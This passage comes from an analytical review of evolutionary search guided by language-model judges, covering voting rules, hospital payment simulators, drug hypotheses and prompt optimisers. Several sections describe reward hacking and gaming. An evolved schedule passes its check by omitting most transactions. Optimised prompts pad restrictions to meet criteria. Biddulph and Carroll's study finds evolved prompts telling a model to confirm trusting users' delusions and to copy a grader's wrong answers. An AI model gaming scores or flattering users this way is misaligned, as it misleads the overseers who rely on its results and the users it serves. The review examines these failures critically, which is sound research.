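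The tests on other votes are good evidence that LLMRule's rules didn't just fit the 74 American votes. But it still matters which votes the rules are evolved on. Rules evolved on 100 artificial votes scored only 0.863 for fairness on the small real votes, compared with 0.940 for rules evolved on real ones. The threshold may explain this, because the fairest existing rule scored only about 0.78 on artificial votes, so the search probably had a much lower standard to meet.

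In one of the auction experiments, overfitting was easy to recognise because theorists already knew the best answer. If F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and f(v) is the density at v, the best auction for a single item ranks bidders by

v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

and keeps the item if every result is negative. Using GPT-3.5, the search found this formula after about 200 steps. In some runs it then moved on to a worse formula that happened to score slightly higher on the 3,000 simulated sets of bids. Scoring candidates on several distributions of bids at once didn't solve the problem. Stronger models, such as GPT-4o, produced the right formula almost immediately, apparently from memory, which wouldn't help with an unsolved problem.

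### When people respond to the rule

Past ballots show how people voted under the old rule. In their tests of LLMRule, Thach and colleagues assumed, without checking, that people would vote the same way and propose the same projects under the new one.

Suppose the sports hall's supporters split it into three phases of $30,000 each, and the same 60 residents approve all three. Each phase then has a priority of 0.60, higher than any other project. The evolved rule funds all three and has too little left for anything else, which is the outcome it was supposed to avoid. The greedy rule, by contrast, encourages people to bundle projects and inflate their budgets, because cost has little effect on its choices.

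*The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (Rey, Schmidt and Maly, 2023) presents a proof that no rule can meet even a weak standard of proportionality and also guarantee that voters never gain by misreporting their preferences. A search could still measure how much voters gain from this tactical voting and penalise rules for it.

An earlier system with two of the same authors did this for a related problem, choosing where to build facilities such as clinics. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Thach, Liu and colleagues, 2025), each simulated resident tried ten false locations in every test case, and the system penalised rules that let residents gain by lying. One evolved rule passed in the five-resident setting used for the search, but by reading its code, the researchers constructed a case with six residents in which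 one could bring a facility closer by lying.

Turnout and ballot design can also change. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,800 participants in which the outcomes of greedy rules depended heavily on ballot format and turnout, while those of Equal Shares were stable. LLMRule's rules also fund projects greedily, so they need to be tested with different ballot formats and turnout levels.

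Simulating how people respond to a policy is more ambitious. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) evolves hospital payment rules in a simulator where care teams can delay patients, reject them, or up-code, which means billing for a more serious condition than the patient has. When fitness rewarded only profit, the search increased up-coding from 0.76 to 0.81. When it also penalised up-coding and poor access to care, the evolved program eliminated up-coding, halved patient rejections and kept 75% of the funds.

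Evolution produced only part of this result. The best program in the researchers' starting library already had no up-coding and almost the same funds, so the search mainly reduced rejections. The search could also edit some of the formulas for how the simulated staff respond, which a real hospital can't do, so some of the improvement may come from assuming better-behaved staff. Wang and colleagues did not calibrate the simulator to real hospitals, and it is more convincing as a warning about narrow fitness scores. In a separate test, stricter audits more than doubled the selection of easy patients but reduced up-coding, so they would have scored well if the fitness score had counted only up-coding.

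### Which policy questions fit this method

A computed score suits policies that are precise rules, such as how to assign school places, order a housing waiting list or divide a grant between districts. A program can run such a rule on past records, and people can agree beforehand on what to measure. If the rule changes how people behave, the search also needs a reasonably accurate model of their response. A good traffic model could score a congestion charge, for example, but the search would then exploit the model's errors instead of a judge's.

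The method doesn't suit most proposals that Policy Synth evolves, such as plans to protect election officials. Even in participatory budgeting, the score covers only how to divide the money among projects residents have already proposed. It can't show whether a proposed playground is worth building, or what nonvoters would have wanted.

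## Software, text and scientific hypotheses evolved under a judge

No program can compute whether a playground is worth building, so a search for proposals like that needs a judge to score them. Researchers have run such searches on software, stories and scientific hypotheses, whose results are easier to check than policies. A higher score from the judge that guided the search is weak evidence of better results, because selection favours whatever that judge overrates. The evidence is stronger if the results also improve on a measure that doesn't come from the judge.

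### A checklist as the fitness score

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, test whether evolution can work when a language model is the only source of scores. Their system, MADE, first has a model break the user's request into yes-or-no requirements. For a chart, these might include whether it is a scatter plot and whether it has a title. A judge checks each candidate against the list, and the fitness score is the share of requirements met:

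fitness = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_k) / k

where v_i is 1 if the candidate meets requirement i and 0 if it doesn't. The judge also describes the candidate's faults in words. The program uses elitism, takes the better half of the population as parents, and has a model revise them in response to the judge's comments. It doesn't use crossover.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a judge is more consistent on narrow questions than on broad ones such as "Is this chart good?" This is plausible, and the model can also use the list of failed requirements to see what to repair. But the formula weights all requirements equally, so a congestion charge that meets nine out of ten scores 0.9 even if the missing one is the legal power to charge drivers.

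The experiments ran three rounds of evolution on a population of four candidates. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, wrote the candidates, and the larger GPT-4o judged them. The programming test was DevAI, which Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. It has 55 tasks with 365 requirements between them. One task is to write a script that hides a word in a picture, and its requirements include the size of the picture and the word to hide. Many requirements depend on others, so a strict count includes a requirement only if the program also meets the ones it depends on.

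| | Best of the initial population | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 55.1% | 64.0% |
| Requirements met, strict count | 48.5% | 61.9% |
| Tasks with every requirement met | 3.64% (2 of 55) | 1.82% (1 of 55) |
| Average cost per task | $0.07 | $0.28 |

On the strict count, the evolved programs met 49 more requirements, but the number of fully solved tasks fell from two to one. A drop of one task could easily be chance, but it is odd because a program that meets every requirement has the highest possible fitness, so elitism should keep it and the search should stop. Perhaps the judge scored the same program differently on another pass, the final assessment differed from the one used in the search, or the two columns come from separate runs. Zhao and colleagues don't say who or what assessed the final programs, so it is unclear whether the 61.9% is independent of the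 judge.

The claim that MADE beats earlier systems by more than 50% rests on a comparison with GPT-Pilot, which met 39.9% of the requirements on the strict count. GPT-Pilot also solved three tasks, two more than MADE. Zhao and colleagues report the same costs and running times for the earlier systems as the 2024 study, so they probably reused its runs. In that study, three experts spent an estimated 86.5 hours checking the programs and agreeing on their verdicts. They found that GPT-Pilot met only 29.0% of the requirements and solved one task. They found that another system, OpenHands, met 28.7%, while its score in the MADE comparison is 26.5%.

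If these are the same programs, the assessment that Zhao and colleagues used scored GPT-Pilot 11 points higher than the experts did and OpenHands 2 points lower. An error that varies this much between systems could explain much of MADE's 13-point gain. Zhuge and colleagues also found that a plain language-model judge agreed with the experts' consensus about 70% of the time, compared with 90% for a judge that could inspect files and gather evidence. Experts working at the same pace could have checked MADE's programs before and after evolution in about 58 hours, which would have shown whether the gain was real.

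MADE was also tested on writing and charts, with a single attempt as the baseline. On BigGen, which covers skills such as reasoning and planning, its average score rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5. GPT-4o was the judge, so the answers may have improved, or they may have come to match what GPT-4o scores highly. Some of the gain may also come from the comments of GPT-4o, a larger model, which the baseline did not receive. GPT-4o's own answers would have been a useful comparison.

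The result on InfoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, is more convincing. On the hard set, the share of answers that met every condition rose from 72% to 95%. The answers became slightly shorter, so padding can't explain the gain. The instructions also state the conditions, so the judge has less to decide.

In the chart test, GPT-4o rated how closely each chart resembled a reference image supplied by the benchmark. The average rose from 46.2 to 59.9 out of 100. When the model that wrote the charts received scores without comments, it reached 54.3, so comments produced about 40% of the gain. The search cost 17 times as much as a single attempt, but the paper doesn't report what the best of 17 attempts would have scored.

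A city's request to reduce congestion contains few conditions that a judge can check by reading a proposal, so the model would have to write most of the checklist itself.

### Why repeatable scores can still be wrong

Zhao and colleagues tested their judge by having it score the same charts several times. In one test, they increased the randomness of its answers, and in another, they added noise to the images or changed their size. They then calculated the intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between charts:

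reliability = Var(between charts) / (Var(between charts) + Var(between repeats))

The result was 0.90 with more randomness and 0.93 with altered images, where 1 means that repeated scores are identical. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that a judge can serve as a fitness function. The test shows that the scores are repeatable, but it doesn't compare them with correct scores, so a judge that only counted the colours in each chart would get a 1.

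Bias can even increase this measure of reliability, so choosing the more reliable judge can mean choosing the worse one. If a judge consistently gives bright charts higher scores, that adds to the variance between charts. Suppose that quality and a separate bias each contribute a variance of 1, and repeated scoring contributes 0.2. Reliability is then 2/2.2, or 0.91, but the correlation between a score and quality is only 1/√2.2, or 0.67. Removing the bias would lower reliability to 1/1.2, or 0.83, but raise the correlation with quality to 0.91.

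The paper also reports that scores were more consistent for charts that scored higher. The published p-values imply that this finding rests on about 15 charts, and in the test with more randomness the relationship could be due to chance (p = 0.098). Even if the relationship holds, a judge can be consistently wrong about high-scoring candidates, which are the ones a search keeps.

### Cancer drugs checked against biological data

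Liu and colleagues provide a much better test of evolution under a judge. Each hypothesis in *HypoEvolve* consists of one of 61 approved drugs and an explanation of how it might work against a given type of cancer. GPT-5.4 mini writes the hypotheses and judges them by comparing pairs. After the search selects a winner, a program looks up the drug in two databases that the judge did not use.

The program applies crossover with probability 0.60. If it does, it then applies mutation with probability 0.15; otherwise it always applies mutation. Of the 94 winning hypotheses, 53 came from the crossover prompt that uses the parents only as inspiration and 7 from the one that merges them, although the two prompts produced similar numbers of offspring. Another 27 came from mutation, mostly by replacing the drug, and 7 were copies that the program made when the model returned no text. Most winners therefore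 came from prompts that encourage a substantial change.

One of the databases, DepMap, records how much cancer cells depend on each gene, based on experiments that disable the genes. Liu and colleagues first considered scoring a drug by how much the cells depend on the genes it targets. By that measure, thalidomide came first, sometimes tied, in 30 of 31 cancer types, because one of its target genes is essential to most cells. They therefore used selectivity, which is the highest value, over all of a drug's targets, of

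median dependency in this cancer − median dependency across all cancers

This lowered the score for thalidomide in acute myeloid leukaemia from 1.000 to 0.004. Imatinib, an established treatment for chronic myelogenous leukaemia, kept a score of 0.967 for that disease. The other database, Open Targets, combines genetic, clinical and published evidence linking a drug's targets to a disease.

| Method | DepMap selectivity | Open Targets association | Model calls per run |
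|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0.039 | 0.163 | 1 |
| Best of 15, ranked by a model | 0.036 | 0.175 | 227 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 0.115 | 0.329 | 31 |
| *HypoEvolve* | 0.171 | 0.426 | 206 |

*HypoEvolve* had the highest average on both measures, and its lead over a single attempt also held for 27 cancer types that hadn't influenced the experiment's design. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning and keeps the most promising, came second at about a sixth of the cost. Chance could explain the difference between the two on Open Targets (p = 0.126), but less easily on DepMap (p = 0.011).

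The judge's scores rose in all 94 runs, which was almost guaranteed because each generation keeps the candidates that the judge ranks highest. To see whether quality rose too, Liu and colleagues used outside measures of how much better each drug scored for its proposed cancer than for other cancers. These improved in 21 of 31 cancer types on DepMap and 25 of 34 on Open Targets. On Open Targets, the average match fell from 0.072 to 0.066 in the last generation while the judge's scores kept rising. This might be an early sign of over-optimisation, but such a small drop could also be noise.

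Liu and colleagues also compared selecting parents by fitness with selecting them at random. Selecting by fitness improved the average and the weakest hypotheses in the final population on both outside measures. The hypothesis the search returned also scored higher, by 0.156 on Open Targets (p = 0.0017) and by 0.090 on DepMap, where the difference could be chance (p = 0.064). But the highest outside score in the final population did not detectably improve. Selecting parents by fitness therefore seems to have helped mainly by removing poor hypotheses, which made the judge's final choice more likely to be a good one.

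*HypoEvolve* has a large lead over the best of 15 hypotheses at about the same cost, but part of that lead may come from poor selection among the 15 rather than from evolution. Plain attempts also produced good drugs. When Liu and colleagues used DepMap itself to pick the best of six single attempts, *HypoEvolve* led by only 0.032, which could easily be chance (p = 0.87). A real search could not use the evaluation data to choose, but the result suggests that the model ranking the 15 hypotheses often missed a good one. *HypoEvolve*'s judge is instructed to favor drugs that exploit a weakness specific to the cancer, which is close to what DepMap selectivity rewards. If the ranking model lacked these instructions, they may explain part of *HypoEvolve*'s lead.

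A further test showed a weakness in the Open Targets measure. Liu and colleagues chose one drug using seven cancer types, then proposed it for the other 27. It averaged 0.483 on Open Targets, while *HypoEvolve* averaged 0.429. On DepMap selectivity, *HypoEvolve* beat the constant drug by 0.092. A system can therefore score well on Open Targets by naming a drug whose targets are linked to many cancers, without learning anything about the cancer in question. The databases also can't show that a drug would help patients, which would take laboratory experiments and clinical trials.

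### Research ideas and stories

*EvoGens* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) evolves ideas for research papers, starting from an existing paper on language technology and ten of its references. GPT-4o mini writes the ideas, and GPT-5 mini scores them from 1 to 10 on six criteria, with the most weight on innovativeness. The program mutates ideas using new literature, which it takes from close to the topic for the highest-ranked ideas, from further away for the middle group, and from distant fields for the lowest-ranked. For crossover, it pairs ideas that differ in meaning. It then groups the offspring by meaning and keeps the best from each group, without elitism.

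A different model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the results with those of four other systems. It rated 21% of the *EvoGens* ideas as high quality, compared with 24% for the best competitor. Three rounds of selection for high scores therefore gave *EvoGens* no advantage in quality when a different model judged the ideas. These figures are doubtful, because they don't fit the published method. To count as high quality, an idea had to win all five rounds of a Swiss-system tournament, which pairs ideas with similar records. Only about one idea in 32, or 3%, can do so, but the reported shares average 19%.

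*EvoGens* did much better on novelty, with 40% of its ideas counted as novel and at most 10% for any competitor. It also led on diversity, by 55% to 42%. A program, not the judge, computed both scores from the similarity of texts. An idea counted as novel if it was sufficiently unlike all the reference papers, so an irrelevant idea would count too. Selection seems to have contributed little to novelty, which was already 42% after one round. Novelty fell to 6% when every idea had the same literature-search instructions. Li and colleagues list the lack of human ratings as a limitation.

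In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), a search evolved short stories, poems and opinions about eating vegetables, and people rated a sample of the results. The search sorted stories by features such as a happy or tragic ending, then kept the one in each category that a model scored highest. People's ratings agreed reasonably well with the model's, and they also found the texts better and more varied than those produced by simpler methods. The paper reports that ready-made scoring models were more prone to reward hacking than a general language model that answers questions about the text. These results are encouraging for short creative texts, which readers can judge on the page, but to judge a policy proposal, a reader has to predict what would happen if someone carried it out.

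### Evolution against repeated sampling

A search can beat a single attempt just by making more attempts. To show that selection and revision help, researchers need to compare evolution with best-of-n on the same budget. The best evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where a program computes the score.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show in *Evolution or Illusion?* how much such comparisons depend on the budget. Using GPT-5 mini, they ran each of three evolutionary programs (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 steps per run. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data to several places cheaply, EvoX ranked last by its average run but first by its best of 40. Longer runs didn't always help either. On a task about scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve got its best result from runs of about 40 steps, and the remaining 160 added nothing. If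 a policy search study reports only one long run, readers may therefore learn little about which method is better or how long it should run.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, then compared the same runs with repeated sampling, in which the model wrote 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone. They measured the budget in tokens, the small pieces of text that providers charge for. An evolutionary step used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens because its prompt contains earlier programs, while an independent attempt used 4,000 to 6,000. On average, one evolutionary step used as many tokens as nearly six independent attempts.

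The next table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best score from sampling, so 1.05 means evolution did 5% better. Each range covers the three evolutionary programs, after the researchers removed invalid results.

| Task | Same number of candidates | Same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spreading points in a triangle) | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
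| Packing circles in a square | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM (scheduling requests to language models) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With equal tokens, evolution gained 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and program. The other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, kept gains of 23 to 28%. Oved and colleagues suggest that repeatedly editing a good solution helps on this problem, while a fresh attempt does almost as well on the other tasks.

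They attribute much of evolution's apparent advantage to unequal budgets, but their own figures show a smaller effect. Giving each method equal tokens instead of equal numbers of candidates lowered the average gain only from 9% to 7%, and moved just one combination from above 5% to below. Removing invalid programs mattered far more. Before they were removed, AdaEvolve's best transaction schedule scored five times as high as the best from sampling, but it included only 3 of the 300 transactions. The scoring program checked that no transaction appeared twice but not that all were present, so a schedule could finish sooner by leaving most of them out. After the correction, AdaEvolve's advantage was 2%.

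This case also shows how selection spreads a scoring error. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same trick, as did more than a third of all candidates. Sampling can't have found the trick in its 8,000 attempts, because its best score wasn't similarly inflated. Evolution rarely found the flaw, since only 3 of its 120 runs on this task ended with an incomplete schedule as their best program. But once a run finds such a trick, it can keep the program and build on it.

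The results also depend on the model that writes the programs. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the gains on the two mathematical tasks were similar to those with GPT-5 mini. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat sampling by an average of 30% on the other three tasks at equal tokens, including more than 50% on Cloudcast. The comparison also ended at the number of tokens used to sample 8,000 programs. By then, more sampling added little on most tasks while evolution was still improving, so longer searches might favour evolution more.

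Evolution helped far more in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), which evolves what a simulated robot or game character can observe and what it gets rewarded for. Each design's fitness was how often an agent trained with it succeeded. On four tasks, the evolved designs succeeded 55 to 97% of the time, while independent attempts averaged 1 to 22%. Even the best of 30 independent attempts fell far short of the evolved design on every task, though 30 is a small sample compared with 8,000.

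*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) includes a method that falls between sampling and evolution. A model writes a batch of programs, then sees a random selection of those that ran successfully and writes another batch. As in evolution, the model can build on earlier work, but the scores don't determine which programs it sees. If this method produced policies as good as those from full evolution, choosing parents by the judge's scores would add nothing.

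### Comparing methods without a quick check

The software experiments don't show how much evolution would improve policy proposals. Their scores came from programs, and even then the largest apparent gain was a scoring error. If evolution beats best-of-n on a language-model judge's own score, that may only mean it was better at finding the judge's mistakes.

Sampling would also probably get fewer than six attempts for each evolved one. In *HypoEvolve*, 167 of the 206 model calls in a run were comparisons between hypotheses. A fresh proposal needs as much judging as an evolved one, so when judging takes most of the budget, writing each proposal with fewer tokens leaves room for few extra candidates. A fair comparison has to count the tokens used for both writing and judging.

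Revision may help policy proposals at first, since drafts often lack a budget or a responsible body, and a judge can flag the omission. But a checklist stops distinguishing between proposals once they meet every item. MADE's average on BigGen was within 0.1 of the maximum after three rounds. Further selection on scores that close to the maximum would mostly reward random scoring errors or small differences in wording.

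Policy has no equivalent of DepMap. The closest substitute may be evaluations of measures governments have already tried, which a program could withhold from the judge and consult after the search. These evaluations do not cover new measures, and their results may not apply to another city. This check would also need a test like the one with the constant drug. A researcher could submit the same bland proposal, such as an awareness campaign with an annual report, for every problem. If it scored as well as the evolved proposals, the check would be measuring something other than how well a proposal fits its problem.

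For Policy Synth, a fair comparison would spend half of a fixed budget on evolution and half on fresh proposals based on the same web research. The same judge would choose ten proposals from each half, and people would rate all twenty without knowing which half each came from. If the evolved proposals got higher Elo ratings from the judge but not higher ratings from people, the additional generations would have improved the score without improving the proposals.

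## Prompts evolved against a judge, and measured cases of gaming

Nobody seems to have run such a blind comparison on policy proposals. The best measurements of gaming come from prompts, the instructions that tell a language model how to do a task. A prompt optimiser repeatedly rewrites a prompt to raise a score, much as a policy search rewrites a proposal. Prompts and proposals are both ordinary prose, so a model can revise either from a list of faults, and a reader can compare early and late versions to see what the search added.

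The main difference between evolving prompts and evolving policy proposals is that a program can test a prompt by running it. If a prompt is supposed to help a model answer exam questions, the program can try it on a thousand questions and score the answers, so a well-phrased prompt that produces bad answers will usually lose. A judge of policy proposals has only the text, so a proposal can win on its phrasing. Gaming is therefore probably easier in a policy search than in most of the experiments below.

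GEPA, introduced in *GEPA* (2025), is a widely used prompt optimiser. According to *Object Aligner* (2026), it is a standard part of DSPy, a popular framework for building programs on language models. GEPA runs a prompt on a small batch of examples and records the model's work and the scores. A second model reads these records, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. GEPA picks the next parent from a Pareto frontier that treats each example as a separate criterion, so a prompt that does best on a few hard examples can survive even if its average score is mediocre. GEPA can also merge two prompts, which is a form of crossover. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) includes this step in its outline of the algorithm, which is written as a request to a coding assistant and ends by asking it, in capital letters, not to cheat.

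Prompts evolved this way can fill up with details of the test. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA rewrote the instructions for a program that carries out tasks on a computer. The instructions grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. The additions included a general checklist and lessons about five named test tasks. One lesson listed phrases that the checking program looked for in the output. Some of these lessons would be useful in real work, but a lesson about one test task does little to help with a different task.

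### Prompts that ask for more than the criteria

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) measures how often optimisers write prompts that game their criteria. The paper's own optimiser, also called PrefPO, draws two prompts from a pool and runs both. A judge compares the outputs, picks one and explains its choice. A model then rewrites the losing prompt, and the program adds the new version to the pool. The judge never sees the prompts, so a prompt can't win because of how it describes itself.

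The test used 148 writing requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a limit of 300 words or a ban on the letter "e". The researchers picked requests that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. GPT-5 judged and rewrote the prompts, and GPT-4o followed them. The researchers compared the method with TextGrad, an older optimiser in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites a single prompt. Both methods ran for 15 rounds on each request.

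| | Requests met in all 20 runs | Prompts flagged for gaming | Average length (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | – | 12.8% | 1 |
| TextGrad | 84.5% | 85.8% | 14.7 |
| PrefPO | 82.4% | 37.2% | 4.7 |
| PrefPO, told to change little | 75.7% | 31% | 2.2 |

A separate judge, GPT-4.1, flagged cases of gaming. Its instructions defined gaming as adding restrictions on structure or format that the criteria don't require, to make a pass more likely. Restrictions on content didn't count. One request was for at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad's prompt required exactly 65. Other prompts lowered a word limit from 300 to 200 or banned words that the request allowed.

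This is less serious than fooling a judge, because a 200-word answer does have fewer than 300 words and the score is correct. The harm, if any, is to qualities that the criteria leave out, since an answer limited to 200 words can't say as much as one of 290. Singhal and colleagues say that such restrictions make the answers worse, but their main results don't include a test of this.

One prompt asked for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, ending with a fixed sentence. TextGrad's version of the prompt ran to 4,002 characters and banned titles, apostrophes, contractions and accented letters anywhere in the poem, although these bans have little to do with the last line. PrefPO's version had 350 characters and passed just as reliably.

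GPT-4.1 judged each prompt three times, and the majority verdict counted. All three verdicts agreed for 83% of TextGrad's prompts and 91% of PrefPO's, but no person checked them, so even consistent verdicts could still be wrong. GPT-4.1 also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimiser had changed. One was a request for business ideas for developing regions, with an instruction to answer in English. Singhal and colleagues therefore advise readers to trust the difference between the two optimisers more than the percentages.

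Even the difference is hard to interpret, because a longer prompt gives the judge more lines to object to. Suppose the judge flagged text at random, with the same chance in every stretch, and a prompt of the original length had a 12.8% chance of a flag. A prompt 14.7 times as long would then have a chance of 1 − 0.872^14.7, or 87%. At 4.7 and 2.2 times the length, the chances would be 47% and 26%. The actual rates were 86%, 37% and 31%, respectively. This doesn't rule out gaming by TextGrad, since added restrictions also make a prompt longer, and its examples are plainly excessive. But people would need to check a sample of the flags to distinguish gaming from the effect of length.

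Singhal and colleagues suspect that PrefPO's prompts stay cleaner because comparing two outputs leads to more cautious edits than criticising one. They also suggest that changes compound less because PrefPO rewrites only the losing prompt. The second explanation may be enough on its own. TextGrad's 15 versions of a prompt have been rewritten eight times on average. PrefPO spreads its 15 rewrites over a growing pool, and if every prompt is equally likely to lose, the average prompt in the final pool has been rewritten only two or three times. On that assumption, each rewrite added about one and a half times the original length in both systems. A policy search that keeps revising the descendants of one winner should produce similar growth, whether its judge compares proposals or criticises them one at a time.

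The extra rewriting helped very little. TextGrad's lead of two percentage points is well within the margin of error, and all versions of PrefPO except the one told to change little had reached about 90% of their final success rate after five rounds.

PrefPO also provides a rare measurement of how well a judge works without an answer key. On nine reasoning tasks with known answers, the evolved prompts averaged 87.5% accuracy when the judge saw the correct answers during the search and 83.9% when it didn't. Simple prompts supplied with the tasks averaged 71.3%. Some of the gain over those prompts may come from telling the model to think step by step, which one of PrefPO's two starting prompts already did. The judge was least useful where it was weak itself. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, which GPT-5 answered correctly only 72% of the time, showing it more examples without the answers brought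 no improvement. A judge may also be weak at comparing policies, since deciding which of two traffic plans would work better is surely harder than resolving a pronoun.

A variant of PrefPO used Elo ratings to choose pairs, as a policy search might, always comparing the two highest-rated prompts. It did no better than random pairing (81.1% against 82.4%). The researchers think a rating based on a single vote contains too little information. The pairing rule also let a single loss eliminate a prompt. Every new prompt started at 1,500, so a prompt that lost its first vote fell below 1,500, the next new prompt outranked it, and the program never compared it again. The program in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, by Wu, Verma and colleagues, also relies on a judge's choices between pairs, but it uses its limited votes on the comparisons expected to provide the most information and then mutates the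 leading prompts.

### Evolved prompts that state the exploit

A prompt influences a model only through its words, so any exploit an optimiser finds has to appear in the prompt in some form. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll tested how openly prompts state these exploits. They built three tasks with deliberate flaws in the scoring and ran GEPA on each. For comparison, they trained models on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's internal numbers, which nobody can read.

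The first task had multiple-choice questions, half of them with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the scoring rewarded models for following the hint. In the second, simulated users described false or doubtful beliefs, and the scoring rewarded models for agreeing with users who trusted AI advice uncritically, but not with sceptical ones. The third task was to build a chain of words in which each word forms a phrase with the next, such as "rock", "roll" and "dice", and then to criticise the chain. The judge read the criticism, so a model that admitted to a weak link could lose points.

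A large majority of the evolved prompts that led to frequent gaming described the exploit. One prompt for the second task sorted users into sceptics and believers and told the model to debunk the fears of the first group and confirm those of the second. Models trained with reinforcement learning gamed the score at similar rates, but their written reasoning mentioned it less consistently. It very rarely mentioned that they were treating users differently according to how trusting the users were.

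The prompts did not always describe the exploit. In an early version of the word task, the model often skipped the self-criticism without any encouragement, so the prompt didn't need to mention it. Other prompts encouraged gaming indirectly. After a model had deleted the main description of an exploit, a leftover list of technical jargon still led the prompted model to support users' delusions. In the first task, a line describing the model as built to interact with a grading script made it copy the script's wrong answer more often. Deleting the descriptions generally lowered the flawed score and improved performance on what the researchers wanted, but the remaining text still caused some gaming.

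Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks in which a model can exploit the flaw without reasoning about it, which favours prompts in the comparison with reinforcement learning. In two of the three tasks, no evolved prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning did, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words.

The result carries over only partly to policy proposals, because a prompt has to state what the model should do, while a proposal only has to contain whatever the judge rewards. Proposal F in the worked example mentions "full regard for low-income residents", and nothing in the text shows that the phrase is there to earn a point. The finding applies more directly to a search that also evolves its instructions for writing proposals, as LLMRule does for voting rules. In such a search, an instruction to mention low-income residents in every proposal would be much easier to spot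 than the phrase itself.

### Whether gains carry over to another judge

If a prompt's higher score depends on a quirk of one judge, the gain should disappear when a different judge scores the results. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, using 2,841 open questions from Swiss law exams. They started from an existing prompt modelled on how law students approach exam questions. In each of six rounds, a model looked at answers that had scored worse than those from the original prompt, then criticised and edited the current prompt. The program kept the version with the highest average score on 240 questions.

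The researchers ran the search separately with two judges, the lenient Qwen3-32B and the stricter DeepSeek-V3, and then had each judge score answers from the prompts evolved with the other judge. The table shows the gain over the original prompt, in points out of 100, on 2,541 questions not used in the search.

| Model that answers | Evolved with Qwen, scored by Qwen | Evolved with Qwen, scored by DeepSeek | Evolved with DeepSeek, scored by DeepSeek | Evolved with DeepSeek, scored by Qwen |
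|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.7 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

Prompts evolved with one judge also raised scores from the other in all eight cases. Prompts evolved with DeepSeek gained 4.2 points on average when DeepSeek judged them and 3.1 when Qwen did. Prompts evolved with Qwen gained more when DeepSeek judged them than when Qwen did, and for three of the four models they also got higher scores from DeepSeek than the prompts evolved with DeepSeek.

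Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the kind of feedback each judge gave. DeepSeek mostly flagged things an answer should not have contained, and the prompts filled up with narrow prohibitions, some copied from individual cases. One barred straying from defamation under Article 303 of the criminal code to other articles. (Article 303 of the Swiss code covers false accusation, but the prompt scored well despite the mistake.) Qwen mostly flagged omissions, which led to general outlines that help with almost any legal question: identify the issues, cite the law, analyse, conclude.

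The researchers recommend optimising with lenient judges. Two judges are too few to support that advice, because Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 differ in many ways besides strictness. The researchers also ran the search only once per condition, and other runs from the same starting point might have produced quite different prompts.

A gain that holds up under a second judge is better evidence of quality, but the two judges may share a bias. They used the same scoring instructions, and both may give longer answers higher scores. The researchers read the ten answers with the largest gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible than the originals. All ten were also longer. A real improvement was most likely to be visible in these ten, so they are weak evidence about a typical gain of four or five points. Having law lecturers grade a random sample, without knowing which prompt had produced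 each answer, would have shown whether the typical answer improved.

For one model, the researchers also used the lowest score from a group of judges as the fitness score. The resulting prompt raised that score by only 0.8 points. It gained 1.0 points when Qwen was the only judge and lost 0.8 when DeepSeek was. The researchers think the judges' conflicting objections kept the search from finding what both would have accepted.

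### Failures in one author's production systems

The experiments so far took place in research settings. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) lists eleven kinds of failure, sorted into four classes, in prompt optimisers that ran for several months in commercial use, mainly on contract reviews. The five-output example used earlier to calculate the effect of a biased score is also his.

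| Class | One example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | A program library silently discarded all errors and contained passwords | The judge called the error handling defensive and gave the library 4 out of 5 |
| Faults in the scoring program or metric | The program replaced unreadable ratings with a 3 | A judge prompt without any rubric won the search |
| Wrong reference answers | A data error marked a faulty contract as compliant | The search deleted correct rules about tax clauses |
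| Reward hacking | A judge favoured certain keywords | The search put them into every explanation |

The second example comes from a search that tried to improve a judge of software quality. A mutation replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose that the scoring program couldn't read, so the program recorded a 3 on every scale. Reference scores tended to lie near the middle, so a constant 3 was slightly closer to them than the judge's real ratings. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the program promoted the placeholder prompt. Wahi discovered the problem only when a person checked.

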